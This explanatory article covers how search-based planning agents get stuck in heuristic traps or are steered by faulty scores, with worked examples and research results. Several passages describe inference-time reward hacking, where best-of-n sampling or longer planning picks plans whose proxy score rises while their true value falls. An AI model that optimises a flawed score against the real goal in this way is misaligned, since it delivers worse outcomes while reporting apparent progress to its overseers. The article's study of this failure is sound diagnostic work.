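# How AI planning agents get stuck or misled by the scores they plan with

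## How a planning agent uses a score

A planning agent is a program that compares possible courses of action before it carries one out. Examples include chess programs, theorem provers, robot controllers that try out movements inside a learned simulation, and language models that write many solutions to a problem and submit one. They all compare options by a number called the score. An agent can fail because its search stops at an option that scores higher than similar options but isn't the best overall. It can also fail because a bad option has the highest score and the search is good enough to find it.

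### States, actions and plans

A state describes the situation at one moment, an action turns one state into another, and a plan is a sequence of actions. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) gives the standard definition of classical planning, in which the outcome of every action is certain and the agent looks for a plan that leads from a given initial state to a state satisfying the goal.

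The terms "state" and "action" also apply to problems that look nothing like a map. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use them for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. A state in AlphaProof is the set of hypotheses and remaining goals in the proof-checking language Lean, and an action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, apply the terms to a language model working through a problem, treating the reasoning written so far as the state and the next reasoning step as the action.

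No agent can follow every plan to its end. A middle-game chess position offers about 35 moves, which gives about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and nearly 3 quadrillion sequences of ten. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47, which would take 10^38 seconds to visit at one per nanosecond. Chess programs therefore look ahead a limited distance and use an evaluation function to score the positions where they stop. They use this score in place of searching further. A robot also needs a score because it can't drop a cup to find out whether it breaks.

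An option's true value is how good it turns out to be, by the designer's standard, when the agent carries it out. The agent usually doesn't know this value while planning. AlphaProof is a partial exception because Lean can check a finished proof with certainty, but AlphaProof still has to estimate the value of unfinished proofs.

### Four kinds of score

A heuristic estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal, so lower is better. On a street grid, it can be the number of blocks left to go east or west plus the number left to go north or south. When nobody can write down such a rule, researchers train a neural network to make the estimate. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) describes how this works in DeepCubeA, a program that solves the Rubik's cube. For each neighbour of a state, the training procedure adds the cost of the step to the network's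 current estimate for that neighbour, and the smallest sum becomes the state's new training target. Only the cost of the step is known, and the rest of the target is an estimate, so an error in one estimate can carry over into the next.

A value function estimates future success or reward from a state, and higher is better. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so a value of −12 means roughly twelve tactics to go. That is a heuristic with its sign flipped, and anyone who moves between the two literatures has to watch the sign. (Where a proof splits into parts that all need proving, AlphaProof counts only the longest part.)

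A verifier is a model or program that rates complete or partial solutions, and higher ratings are again better. Unit tests are a verifier for code. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compare two learned verifiers for partial solutions to mathematics problems in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. An outcome-supervised value model estimates the probability that the solution so far will end in the right answer, so it is effectively a value function. A process-supervised reward model predicts whether a step is correct. The two ratings can disagree because a step can be correct algebra without bringing the solution any closer to the answer.

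The fourth kind of score comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. The model in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how the list changes with each action. A plan's score is the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of a picture of the goal, so lower is better. Both the prediction and the distance can be wrong. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where the prediction was good but the distance was misleading. In a simple two-room environment, the distance between embeddings stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could improve the score.

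### Six states and a faulty heuristic

A small example shows how different searches use the same faulty score. Six states are joined by links of length 1. The agent starts at S, and its goal is G. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| State | Links to | True remaining cost | Learned heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | A, C | 3 | 3 |
| A | S, B | 4 | 2 |
| B | A | 5 | 1 |
| C | S, D | 2 | 4 |
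| D | C, G | 1 | 1 |
| G (goal) | D | 0 | 0 |

The heuristic is right at S, D and G. It is too low at A and B, which lie on a dead-end branch, and too high at C, which lies on the only route to the goal. Training like DeepCubeA's can leave such errors uncorrected. One step from A to B plus the heuristic's value of 1 at B makes 2, which is already its value at A, so an update at A changes nothing until the value at B changes.

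Hill-climbing, the simplest search, repeatedly moves to a neighbour with a strictly lower heuristic value. It stores only the current state, so it needs almost no memory. From S it goes to A (2) and then to B (1). B's only neighbour is A, which has a higher value, so the search stops at B, five steps from the goal.

This search is stuck because it has stopped at B, which has a heuristic value of 1, even though G has a better value of 0. Hill-climbing cannot reach G without first moving to a state with a worse value than B's. B is a local minimum, a state other than the goal whose neighbours all have worse heuristic values. The same procedure would go through C and D to G if it used the true costs instead of the heuristic.

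Greedy best-first search keeps a queue of the states it has discovered but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means generating its neighbours. It always expands the queued state with the lowest heuristic value. It too begins with S, A and B. But C is still in the queue with a value of 4, and once B yields nothing new, C is the only state left. Expanding C uncovers D, and expanding D uncovers G. The faulty heuristic made this search waste two expansions and the memory for the queue, but the search still found a solution. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) notes that greedy best-first search finds a plan whenever one exists, provided the state space is finite. In a large space, this can still take a very long time.

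A* uses a similar queue but ranks states differently. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) gives the formulas: A* ranks a state by f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching it and h is the heuristic, while greedy best-first search uses h alone. Weighted A* multiplies h by a number above 1, which puts it between the two. In the example, f is 3 at S, A and B and 5 at C, so A* makes the same detour. A* returns a lowest-cost path if the heuristic never overestimates. The 4 at C breaks this condition, and Hadar and colleagues point out that neural-network heuristics need not meet it.

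Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial plans at each depth and permanently discards the others. With a beam of one, it keeps A, drops C, and fails just as hill-climbing does. With a beam of two, it keeps both A and C, then B and D, and finds G at the next step. In the version that Yu and colleagues study, a language model writes K candidate partial solutions and a verifier scores them. The search keeps the b highest-scoring candidates and generates K/b continuations of each. If the verifier ranks every sound partial solution below the cut, later steps cannot recover any of them.

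### Searches that sample

Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of computer Go, grows a tree unevenly, adding states where the results so far look promising. In the basic form that Plaat describes, the program follows a path from the root to the edge of the tree, adds a new state there, and plays random moves to the end of the game. It then updates the visit and win counts of every state on the path. AlphaProof and its relatives use a learned value function instead of the random play used in early programs.

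On the way down, the program has to choose between a branch that has done well and one it has hardly tried. The common rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It picks the child j with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where w_j is the child's wins, n_j its visits, n the visits to its parent, and C a constant that the designer sets. Take C = 1 and a parent with 12 visits. A child with 6 wins in 10 visits gets 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. A child with 1 win in 2 visits gets 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, and the search goes there, although its win rate is lower. The second term shrinks as visits accumulate, so a weak branch loses its advantage after a few more tries.

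Robot movements are continuous, so a planner can't work through a list of neighbouring plans. Planners with world models often use the cross-entropy method instead. It draws many action sequences at random, scores each with the world model, keeps the best few (the elites), shifts the distribution it draws from to match them, and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examined released planners that draw 300 sequences and keep 30 in each of 30 iterations, so one plan takes 9,000 evaluations. The planner returns the mean of the final distribution, which may not be a sequence it scored. The method can also get stuck, because once the distribution has narrowed, it rarely draws sequences far from the current mean. Many systems execute only the first part of the plan and then plan again from what the camera shows, which limits how long they act on a bad prediction.

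Best-of-n, which has no iterations, draws n complete answers from a model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out this algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They call the score a proxy reward and the true value a true or gold reward, as does much of the language-model literature.

Repeated sampling also draws many answers, but researchers usually report its coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one answer is correct. Because coverage involves no choice among the answers, it is an upper limit on the fraction of problems an agent could answer correctly from those samples. The agent reaches that limit only if it can recognise a correct answer whenever it has one.

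### When a better score means a worse plan

Suppose an agent has to choose between two finished plans, each with a score and a true value, where higher is better for both. P has a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.7. Q has a score of 1.0 and a true value of 0.1. A search that finds only P returns P and does fairly well. A search that finds both returns Q, which has the best available score but is a far worse plan. This second search is steered, meaning that it finds options with better scores and worse true value.

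The damage grows with the number of samples. If a generator produces Q one time in ten and P otherwise, a single sample has an average true value of 0.64. Best-of-10 draws Q at least once in 65% of runs, which lowers the average to 0.31, and best-of-50 lowers it to 0.10. But the average score rises from 0.91 to 0.97 to nearly 1.00, so someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Q is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated.

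Tian and colleagues measured the same divergence in a planner with a learned world model. The task was to get through a door in a wall. They executed the planner's current plan after every iteration of the cross-entropy method. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations but on 39% after 30, although the world model's predicted cost fell throughout.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. They deliberately added errors to the verifier, then rescored the chosen actions without the errors. On a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the error-free reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. They picked that task because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 of their cases, choosing among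 75 candidates with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than taking a single candidate, with a safe completion rate of 47.0% rather than 43.8%. A perfect verifier raised the rate to 49.8%.

An agent can be both stuck and misled in the same run. When hill-climbing moved from S to B, the heuristic value improved from 3 to 1 while the true remaining cost rose from 3 to 5. A larger search budget, meaning more candidates, iterations or steps of lookahead, can help in this run because a search that continues past B can reach G, which the heuristic will rank first. In the choice between P and Q, continuing past P only makes the search more likely to find Q.

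## Deciding whether the search or the score failed

When an agent fails, its builder can work on the search or the score, and a quick test often shows which one failed. The builder takes a problem the agent failed, finds a plan that works, and rates that plan with the agent's own score. If the working plan scores better than the agent's plan, the search failed, because the agent would have chosen the working plan if it had found it. If it scores worse, the score failed.

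Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. In one example, a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the recogniser's own model gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the one it produced, the builder should try a wider beam. If the probability is equal or lower, the builder should improve how the model estimates probabilities. Ng advises running the test on every failure in a development set. If the score causes 95% of the failures, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

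### Applying the test

The agent chose between two finished plans, P and Q, and returned Q, which scores 1.0. P is the better plan but scores 0.9, so the score failed. On the six-state map, where lower heuristic values are better, hill-climbing stopped at B, which has a value of 1. The plan that works runs through C and D to G, which has a value of 0. The search failed because it stopped before reaching the state with the better value.

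The verdict on the map depends only on where the two plans end, but their intermediate steps also show an error in the score. The heuristic values are 3, 4, 1 and 0 along the good plan, and 3, 2 and 1 along the agent's plan. Hill-climbing went wrong at its first step, where the heuristic gave C a 4 and A a 2. This is a mixed case, because either a search that keeps C in a queue or a heuristic that is right about both A and C would fix it. (Correcting C alone, to its true cost of 2, would only produce a tie with A.) So it helps to rate the good plan at every point where the search had to choose. For partial solutions in mathematics, Yu and colleagues similarly separate failures in which the language model wrote no valid candidate from failures in which the verifier discarded the valid ones.

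*Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies a stricter version of the test to planners that use visual world models. The good plan must score better than every candidate the planner tried, not just the plan it returned. The difference matters for the cross-entropy method, which returns an average it may never have scored.

Even when the test finds that the search failed, a bigger search may not help. Suppose the agent had returned a third plan with a score of 0.8. P scores 0.9, so the test would count this as a search failure, but a bigger search might find Q at 1.0 and do worse than before. When the test finds that the score failed, the search may still have missed another good plan that scores better than the one in the test. Verdicts also change with the task. In *Search or Scoring?*, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of one world model's failures on a pushing task into failures of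 the score.

### Where to get a plan that works

On a small problem, exhaustive search finds both the plan with the best true value and the plan with the best score. The six-state map is small enough, and so are cut-down versions of many real problems.

A simulator helps when the problem is too large to search completely. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) ran every candidate from the last round of a cross-entropy search in a separate copy of the simulator. This separates runs where no final candidate succeeds, runs where one succeeds but a failing candidate has the best score, and runs where the best-scored candidate succeeds but the average that the planner executes fails. With a small search on two tasks, only 24% to 36% of runs had a successful candidate in the last round, and the best-scored candidate succeeded in most of those, so the search was the main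 limit. On a maze task with a larger search, the share of runs with a successful candidate was 14 to 16 percentage points above the success rate of the best-scored candidate, so in some runs the score ranked a failing plan above a successful one. A planner can't choose plans by their simulator results in normal use, because the real outcome of each candidate isn't available to it.

Sometimes the agent has already produced a good plan itself. In the door task, the cross-entropy planner succeeds less often with more iterations. On 61 problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one. The failing plan had the better predicted cost every time.

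People are the other common source of reference solutions. In Ng's example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, and a human pilot's landing is the reference. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible. In speech recognition, the human transcript serves the same purpose. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) found that the correct transcript had a higher probability than the program's output in at most 1% of sentences. Much more often, the correct transcript was not the most probable one. The measured share is a minimum for search errors, because the search could also have missed a wrong transcript that was more probable than its output.

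### Raising the search budget

The second step is to run the agent on the same problems with increasing search budgets and plot each returned plan's score alongside its true value. This requires a way to measure true value, but not a reference plan.

| Score as the budget grows | True value | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Stuck | Hill-climbing with more steps after it reaches B |
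| Better | Worse | Steered | Best-of-n with P and Q |
| Better | Better | Healthy | Beam search on the map, widened from one to two |

Curves can also be flat because the search has already found the plan with the best score. The first test distinguishes this from a stuck search, which has missed a plan that scores better. In a fourth pattern, the score improves but the true value stays flat, so evaluating the extra candidates is wasted effort.

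In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) show how much the curves depend on the score. They ran beam search with widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 reasoning questions, using three language models of about 7 billion parameters. They scored candidate solutions either by the model's own confidence in its text or with a process reward model. With the confidence score, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen (71.3% to 71.4%) and fell for Llama (59.7% to 54.3%) and Mistral (42.4% to 38.5%). With the process reward model, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. In the 25 cases they examined where Mistral was right at width 1 and wrong at width 4 under the confidence score, the wrong solutions consistently had the better scores. This comparison is the first test again, with the width-1 answer as the reference.

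Noise can produce any of these patterns. The standard errors for Llama were 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so its fall of 5.4 points is only about one and a half times the combined error. Mistral's accuracy with the process reward model went from 50.8% at width 2 to 47.9% at width 3 and then to 51.2% at width 4, so someone who stopped at 3 might have concluded that the search had passed its best width. Noise also affects the first test, because a single comparison is weak evidence when the two scores are very close. In one case that Dalal and colleagues traced, a wrong answer scored 0.009 higher than the right one, and 44% of the choices in that subject had a margin below 0.1.

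The range of budgets tested can also be too small. Suppose an agent runs greedy best-first search on the six-state map and returns the state with the lowest heuristic value found so far. After two expansions it returns B, which has a better score than S but is farther from the goal. After three it still returns B. The score seems to have steered the agent away from the goal and left it stuck, but two more expansions bring it to G. Dalal and colleagues suggest a pilot run that compares width 2 with width 1, which takes little compute but could miss a recovery of this kind. Their own experiments could not locate the opposite change, the width at which the process reward model stops helping, because at width 4 one subject with one random seed took about a week on a GPU.

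A wrong measure of true value is harder to notice, because the curves can look normal. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had a language model write 128 translations of each sentence and chose among them with an automatic quality metric. Choosing with a metric called MetricX cut the average error on that metric from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the rating from a different learned metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 to 85.5. But human raters found that choosing by a single metric gave no improvement over greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time. The two learned metrics shared errors, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A measure of true value should be as different from the score as is practical, and should come partly from people or from real execution.

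Even a clear pattern doesn't show which part of the score is at fault. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a scene in which a planner with four updates chose a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded. With eight or twelve updates, it found a plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 but failed. The paper's list of possible causes includes wrong predictions, a misleading distance to the goal and later decisions in the same run.

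### Search errors and model errors in translation

Researchers in machine translation have long used this distinction. A translation program searches for the sentence with the highest probability under its model, so the probability is the score. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as a failure to find the best-scored translation, and a model error as a case where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Counting search errors exactly requires knowing the best-scored translation. *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2001) compared fast search methods with a slow optimal one for the statistical systems of the time.

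In those older systems, wider beams usually gave better scores and better translations. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs, measuring quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. In almost every case, quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing the score by the translation's length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell at greater widths. These systems were being steered, as the table above defines it.

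Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the highest-scoring translation for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. There are too many possible translations to check one by one, but each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows. Their program started with the score of the beam search's translation and abandoned every partial translation whose score fell below that of the best complete translation so far, which guaranteed that it would find the highest-scoring one.

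| Search | Missed the best-scored translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model gave its top score to an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search with a beam of 100 still missed the top-scored translation for 53.6% of sentences, and these search errors kept many empty translations out of the output. Because the system had both search errors and model errors, a builder who counted only the search errors would have fixed the search and made the translations worse. A larger model still scored an empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. Forbidding very short outputs mostly moved the problem to slightly longer ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search did slightly better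 than beam search, with a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0 on the 48% of sentences where exact search finished.

The guarantee carries over from classical search because this learned score can only get worse as a translation grows. A verifier's rating or a value function can rise as a plan grows, so the same pruning could discard the best plan. Dividing the score by length also breaks this condition, so Stahlberg and Byrne had to keep a separate bound for each length.

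An empty translation can be the most probable output because each added word lowers a sentence's probability. If each of 20 words has a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. An empty output with a probability of one in 100,000 is more probable than that, although the model would almost never produce one if it wrote at random. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame the rule of taking the most probable output rather than the model. When they drew 1,000 random translations per sentence, an empty one appeared for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, depending on the languages, and then usually only once. They preferred to choose the sample most similar on average to the others. With 30 samples, this method did better than beam search on average for languages with little training data, but worse for German and English.

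Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model can give its highest score to a useless output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation still scores highest if fewer than a third of the examples are bad. For a scientific abstract with 2^100 good versions, the fraction of bad examples would have to be below about 10^-29. Their exact searches found that the highest-scoring output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the language model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions.

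On both arguments, the trouble should depend on how many answers are acceptable. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, using the same kind of network on two tasks. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the best-scored output for more than 20% of sentences, and wide beams lowered quality. In grammar correction, where few corrections are acceptable, beams wider than 10 always found the best-scored output and quality levelled off. So a builder who scores plans by their probability should expect the score to steer the search towards bad plans mainly where many different plans would work.

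It is less clear whether wide beams still harm translation by large language models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests they may not. With a translator built on Llama 2, a beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU against 39.2 for near-greedy sampling, and the two were almost level on a learned metric, at 83.9 and 83.5. But a beam of 5 is too narrow to show the decline that Koehn and Knowles found at wider beams for most languages.

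## Finding the places where a score traps a search

When the tests show that the search failed, the builder still has to find where it got stuck. Classical search theory includes proofs that some searches always reach the goal, and it has exact terms for the regions of a state space where others stall. But learned scores meet only some of the conditions these proofs require.

### What classical search guarantees

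Greedy best-first search always finds a plan in a finite state space because it never discards a state. At worst, it expands every other state before the goal. This holds for any heuristic, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written rule.

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, and A* needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee a cheapest path. Suppose A* had one and were about to return a path that is not the cheapest. Its queue would still hold a state on the cheapest path, reached at the lowest possible cost g. Because h is at most the true remaining cost, that state's f = g + h is at most the cost of the cheapest path, so A* would have expanded it first.

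The proof for weighted A* is almost the same. With a weight of w, the waiting state ranks at g + wh, which is at most w times the cost of the cheapest path, so the returned path costs at most w times the minimum. *Policy-Space Search* (2024) gives this bound for a heuristic that is admissible, equals 0 at every goal and is consistent, meaning that no action lowers h by more than the action's cost. Greedy best-first search is the case of an infinite weight, so the cost of its path has no such bound.

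Neural heuristics usually aren't admissible because people typically train them to minimise squared error, which penalises an estimate that is 2 too high as much as one that is 2 too low. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026), estimates trained this way fluctuate around the true cost, so many are too high.

On the six-state map, the heuristic is 2 too high at C. This doesn't affect the path A* returns, because only one route leads to G. But suppose a direct road of length 4 also joined S to G. After A* expanded S, A and B, the queue would contain G with f = 4 and C with f = 5. A* would therefore return the direct road and miss the route through C and D, which has length 3.

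If no estimate is too high by more than δ, the same proof shows that A* returns a path whose cost is at most δ above the minimum. Here δ is 2, so A* could not have returned a path with a cost above 5.

The 2026 paper's remedy is to penalise overestimates more heavily in training and then subtract the largest overestimate found on a validation set. On the map, subtracting 2 from every value (and raising negative results to 0) lowers C's value to 2. A* then finds the path that costs 3, but it expands five states before it reaches G, instead of three. Wilt and Ruml (2016) explain in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* that A* must expand every state it encounters whose f is below the cost of the lowest-cost path, and lower estimates put more states below that cost.

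The correction depends on the validation set and may fail when the search visits states unlike any in it. _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_ (2025) used another training method, with pattern databases as the targets, and reduced overestimates to about one state in a million. Pattern databases are tables of exact solution lengths for simplified versions of a puzzle. Even with so few errors, a search that evaluated ten million states would meet about ten overestimates, and a single one on the shortest solution can be enough to lose the guarantee of finding it.

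### Kinds of trap

A search that is certain to reach the goal can still spend a long time in the wrong region. *When Gravity Fails* (Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz, 1997) defined several kinds of region for problems in which the agent can reverse every move. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) extended the definitions to problems with one-way moves. The table gives simplified versions, in which lower heuristic values are better.

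| Term | Definition | On the six-state map |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A connected set of states with the same value, as large as possible | Each state by itself, since no two neighbours have the same value |
| Exit | A state on a plateau with a neighbour of lower value | S, A, C and D |
| Local minimum | A plateau without exits, when lower values exist elsewhere | B |
| Bench | A plateau where some states are exits and others are not | None |
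| Dead end | A state from which no path leads to the goal | None |
| Heuristic depression | A connected region whose values are too low compared with those on its border | A and B, with S on the border |

If the heuristic were 3 at A instead of 2, S and A would form a bench, a plateau with a way down, here from A to B. Strict hill-climbing would stop at S because S would have no better neighbour, but a search that accepts equal values could cross to A and then move down to B.

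The agent can walk back from A and B, so the branch through them is not a dead end in the technical sense. If the link from S to A were one-way, both states would be dead ends. A heuristic can give a dead end an infinite value so that the search drops it. The values at A and B are finite, so these dead ends would be "unrecognised". Hoffmann proved that every region of unrecognised dead ends contains a local minimum with no way out, as long as only goals have a value of 0.

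A depression can include states that are not local minima. A has a better neighbour, B, but an agent at A must still pass through higher values to reach the goal. *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Hernández and Baier, 2014) describes Ishida's older definition of a depression as the largest connected region where no value exceeds any value on the border. A and B meet this condition, but the largest such region also includes S, because the next state, C, has a value of 4. If C had its true value of 2, the region would contain only A and B.

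Hernández and Baier's own definition includes the cost of getting out. A region is a depression if every state s inside it and every state s′ on its border satisfy

$$h(s) < k(s, s') + h(s')$$

where k(s, s′) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to s′ through the region. On the six-state map, this gives the same largest region as Ishida's definition. The two can differ greatly in larger spaces. In Hernández and Baier's grid examples, an agent that corrected its heuristic as it walked visited every state of the cost-sensitive depression two or three times before it escaped. In a wider grid the agent wandered for longer, but Ishida's depression stayed the same size.

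How hard it is to leave a trap depends partly on the exit distance, which is the number of steps from a state to the nearest state that has the same value and a better neighbour. For B, the nearest such state is D, which has a value of 1 and is next to G. D is four steps away, and the path crosses C, so the search has to accept a value 3 worse than B's on the way.

### Traps in logic puzzles and planning problems

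Frank and colleagues measured traps in satisfiability problems. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. The score is the number of unsatisfied clauses. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one variable. They generated solvable problems with 100 variables and 380 to 460 clauses. They used GSAT, a local search program, to reach states with few unsatisfied clauses, and then mapped the whole plateau around each one.

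About 85% of the plateaus with one unsatisfied clause were local minima. In problems with 430 clauses, the median minimum contained 48 states, but 35 of about 900 contained more than 1,000, and some had as many as 10,000. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times as large as minima, though most had many exits. In a test on smaller problems, GSAT's local minima usually had an escape route that broke only one more clause, but finding it could require searching tens of thousands of states.

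These figures describe only the plateaus that GSAT reached, and they don't carry over directly to neural networks. GSAT's score is a count of clauses, which is a whole number, so neighbouring states often tie. Frank and colleagues thought plateaus unlikely when the score is a real number, as a network's output is. A network tends to give slightly different values even to states it can't distinguish, which can turn one flat region into many tiny local minima. To find plateaus in a learned score, a builder should treat two values as equal if they differ by less than the score's usual error.

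Hoffmann studied a heuristic called h⁺ in 30 standard planning domains, each a family of similar problems of different sizes. h⁺ is the length of the shortest plan in a simplified world where actions never undo anything, so a truck that drives to another town counts as being in both places. In 24 of the domains, h⁺ had no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of those 24, every local minimum had an exit within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem, and 13 of the 17 had no local minima. In 12 of the 17, every bench also had an exit within a fixed number of steps.

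When no neighbouring state has a better value, Hoffmann's planner, FF, searches outwards from the current state, first one step away, then two, until it finds a state that does. The work grows exponentially with the distance, so a fixed limit on the distance keeps the search manageable. In a parcel-delivery domain, FF with h⁺ never has to look more than 2 steps ahead. A cruder heuristic that counts undelivered parcels also has a fixed limit, but FF would have to look 12 steps ahead with it. With ten actions available in each state, that means about a trillion states instead of a hundred.

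Many of these domains have no local minima because the best next action in the real problem is also part of a shortest plan in the simplified one. If the action undoes nothing the rest of the simplified plan needs, h⁺ falls. If it undoes something, one extra action can restore it, so h⁺ stays level or falls. The agent can therefore always move towards the goal without h⁺ rising.

This argument fails when the simplified plan takes a shortcut that doesn't exist in reality. Suppose a robot arm has to move a stack of blocks onto another block and keep them in the same order. It must first take the whole stack apart, which raises h⁺. The exit distance grows with the height of the stack, without limit. In a version of the domain that leaves out the arm and moves blocks directly, h⁺ has no local minima.

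Hoffmann's proofs don't extend to a network trained to imitate h⁺, because the proofs rely on exactly how h⁺ changes with each action. He had to study even FF's own heuristic, a fast approximation of h⁺, separately. He proved that it identifies the same dead ends as h⁺, and found in experiments that it kept most of the other properties in many domains.

### Measuring the traps in a new heuristic

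A builder can start by running greedy best-first search and plotting the heuristic value of each state in the order the search expands them. On the six-state map, the values are 3, 2, 1, 4, 1 and 0. The value jumps from 1 to 4 when the search runs out of states in the trap and goes back to C. A long run of equal values would indicate a plateau.

Wilt and Ruml (2016) used a similar plot of the lowest value in the queue to explain a surprising result. They compared two heuristics on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks and four pegs. The first counted only the moves needed to put the 8 largest disks in place. The second added the moves needed for the 4 smallest, which made it more accurate.

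| Heuristic | States expanded by A* | States expanded by greedy best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 largest disks | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| 8 largest plus 4 smallest | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

The more accurate heuristic halved the work for A* but made greedy best-first search expand 47 times as many states. The lowest value in the queue fell steadily to 0 with the less accurate heuristic, but rose and fell repeatedly with the more accurate one. That heuristic could give a state a low value just because its small disks were in place, even if they had to move again before the large ones could.

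The builder can measure how deep a trap is by searching outwards from the state where the agent stopped and counting the steps to the first state with a better value. From B, the count is five, one more than the exit distance. This count suits learned scores because it doesn't need a second state with exactly the same value.

The size of local minima is less informative. In _When does Weighted A* Fail?_, Wilt and Ruml (2012) compared two versions of a sliding-tile puzzle with different move costs. Local minima averaged 2.48 states in the version where greedy best-first search worked well and 2.47 in the version where it worked badly. Small minima can lie inside larger ones, and the search may have to expand every state in many of them before it expands the higher-valued state that leads out.

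### Rank correlation

Greedy best-first search uses only the order of the heuristic values, so the builder can test whether that order is right. A statistic called Kendall's tau looks at every pair of states and checks whether the heuristic and the true distance agree about which state is closer to the goal:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and a random order gives about 0.

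The six states make 15 pairs. The heuristic agrees with the true distance on 8 and disagrees on 6, and it gives B and D the same value. Tau is therefore 2/15, or 0.13. A variant called tau-b, which adjusts for ties, gives 0.14. All six disagreements are among S, A, B and C, which the heuristic puts in reverse order.

Wilt and Ruml (2016) calculated tau for ten test problems, measuring the true distance in steps rather than cost. In the six where greedy best-first search worked well, tau ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. In the four where it was slower than weighted A*, tau ranged from −0.03 to 0.38. The heuristic's average percentage error didn't separate the two groups. It was 29.47% for a Towers of Hanoi puzzle where greedy search worked and 29.49% for a sliding-tile puzzle where it didn't.

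They put the dividing line at about 0.4, a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of puzzles. They also found an exception in one road network. The heuristic there had almost no correlation with the number of steps, but greedy search still did well because the heuristic's correlation with the remaining cost was 0.95.

The test also works for learned heuristics. In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016), tau predicted performance in greedy search better than root-mean-square error did. The order tested has to be the one the search uses, which for A* is the order of f. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) found that a heuristic trained for greedy best-first search could perform poorly with A*.

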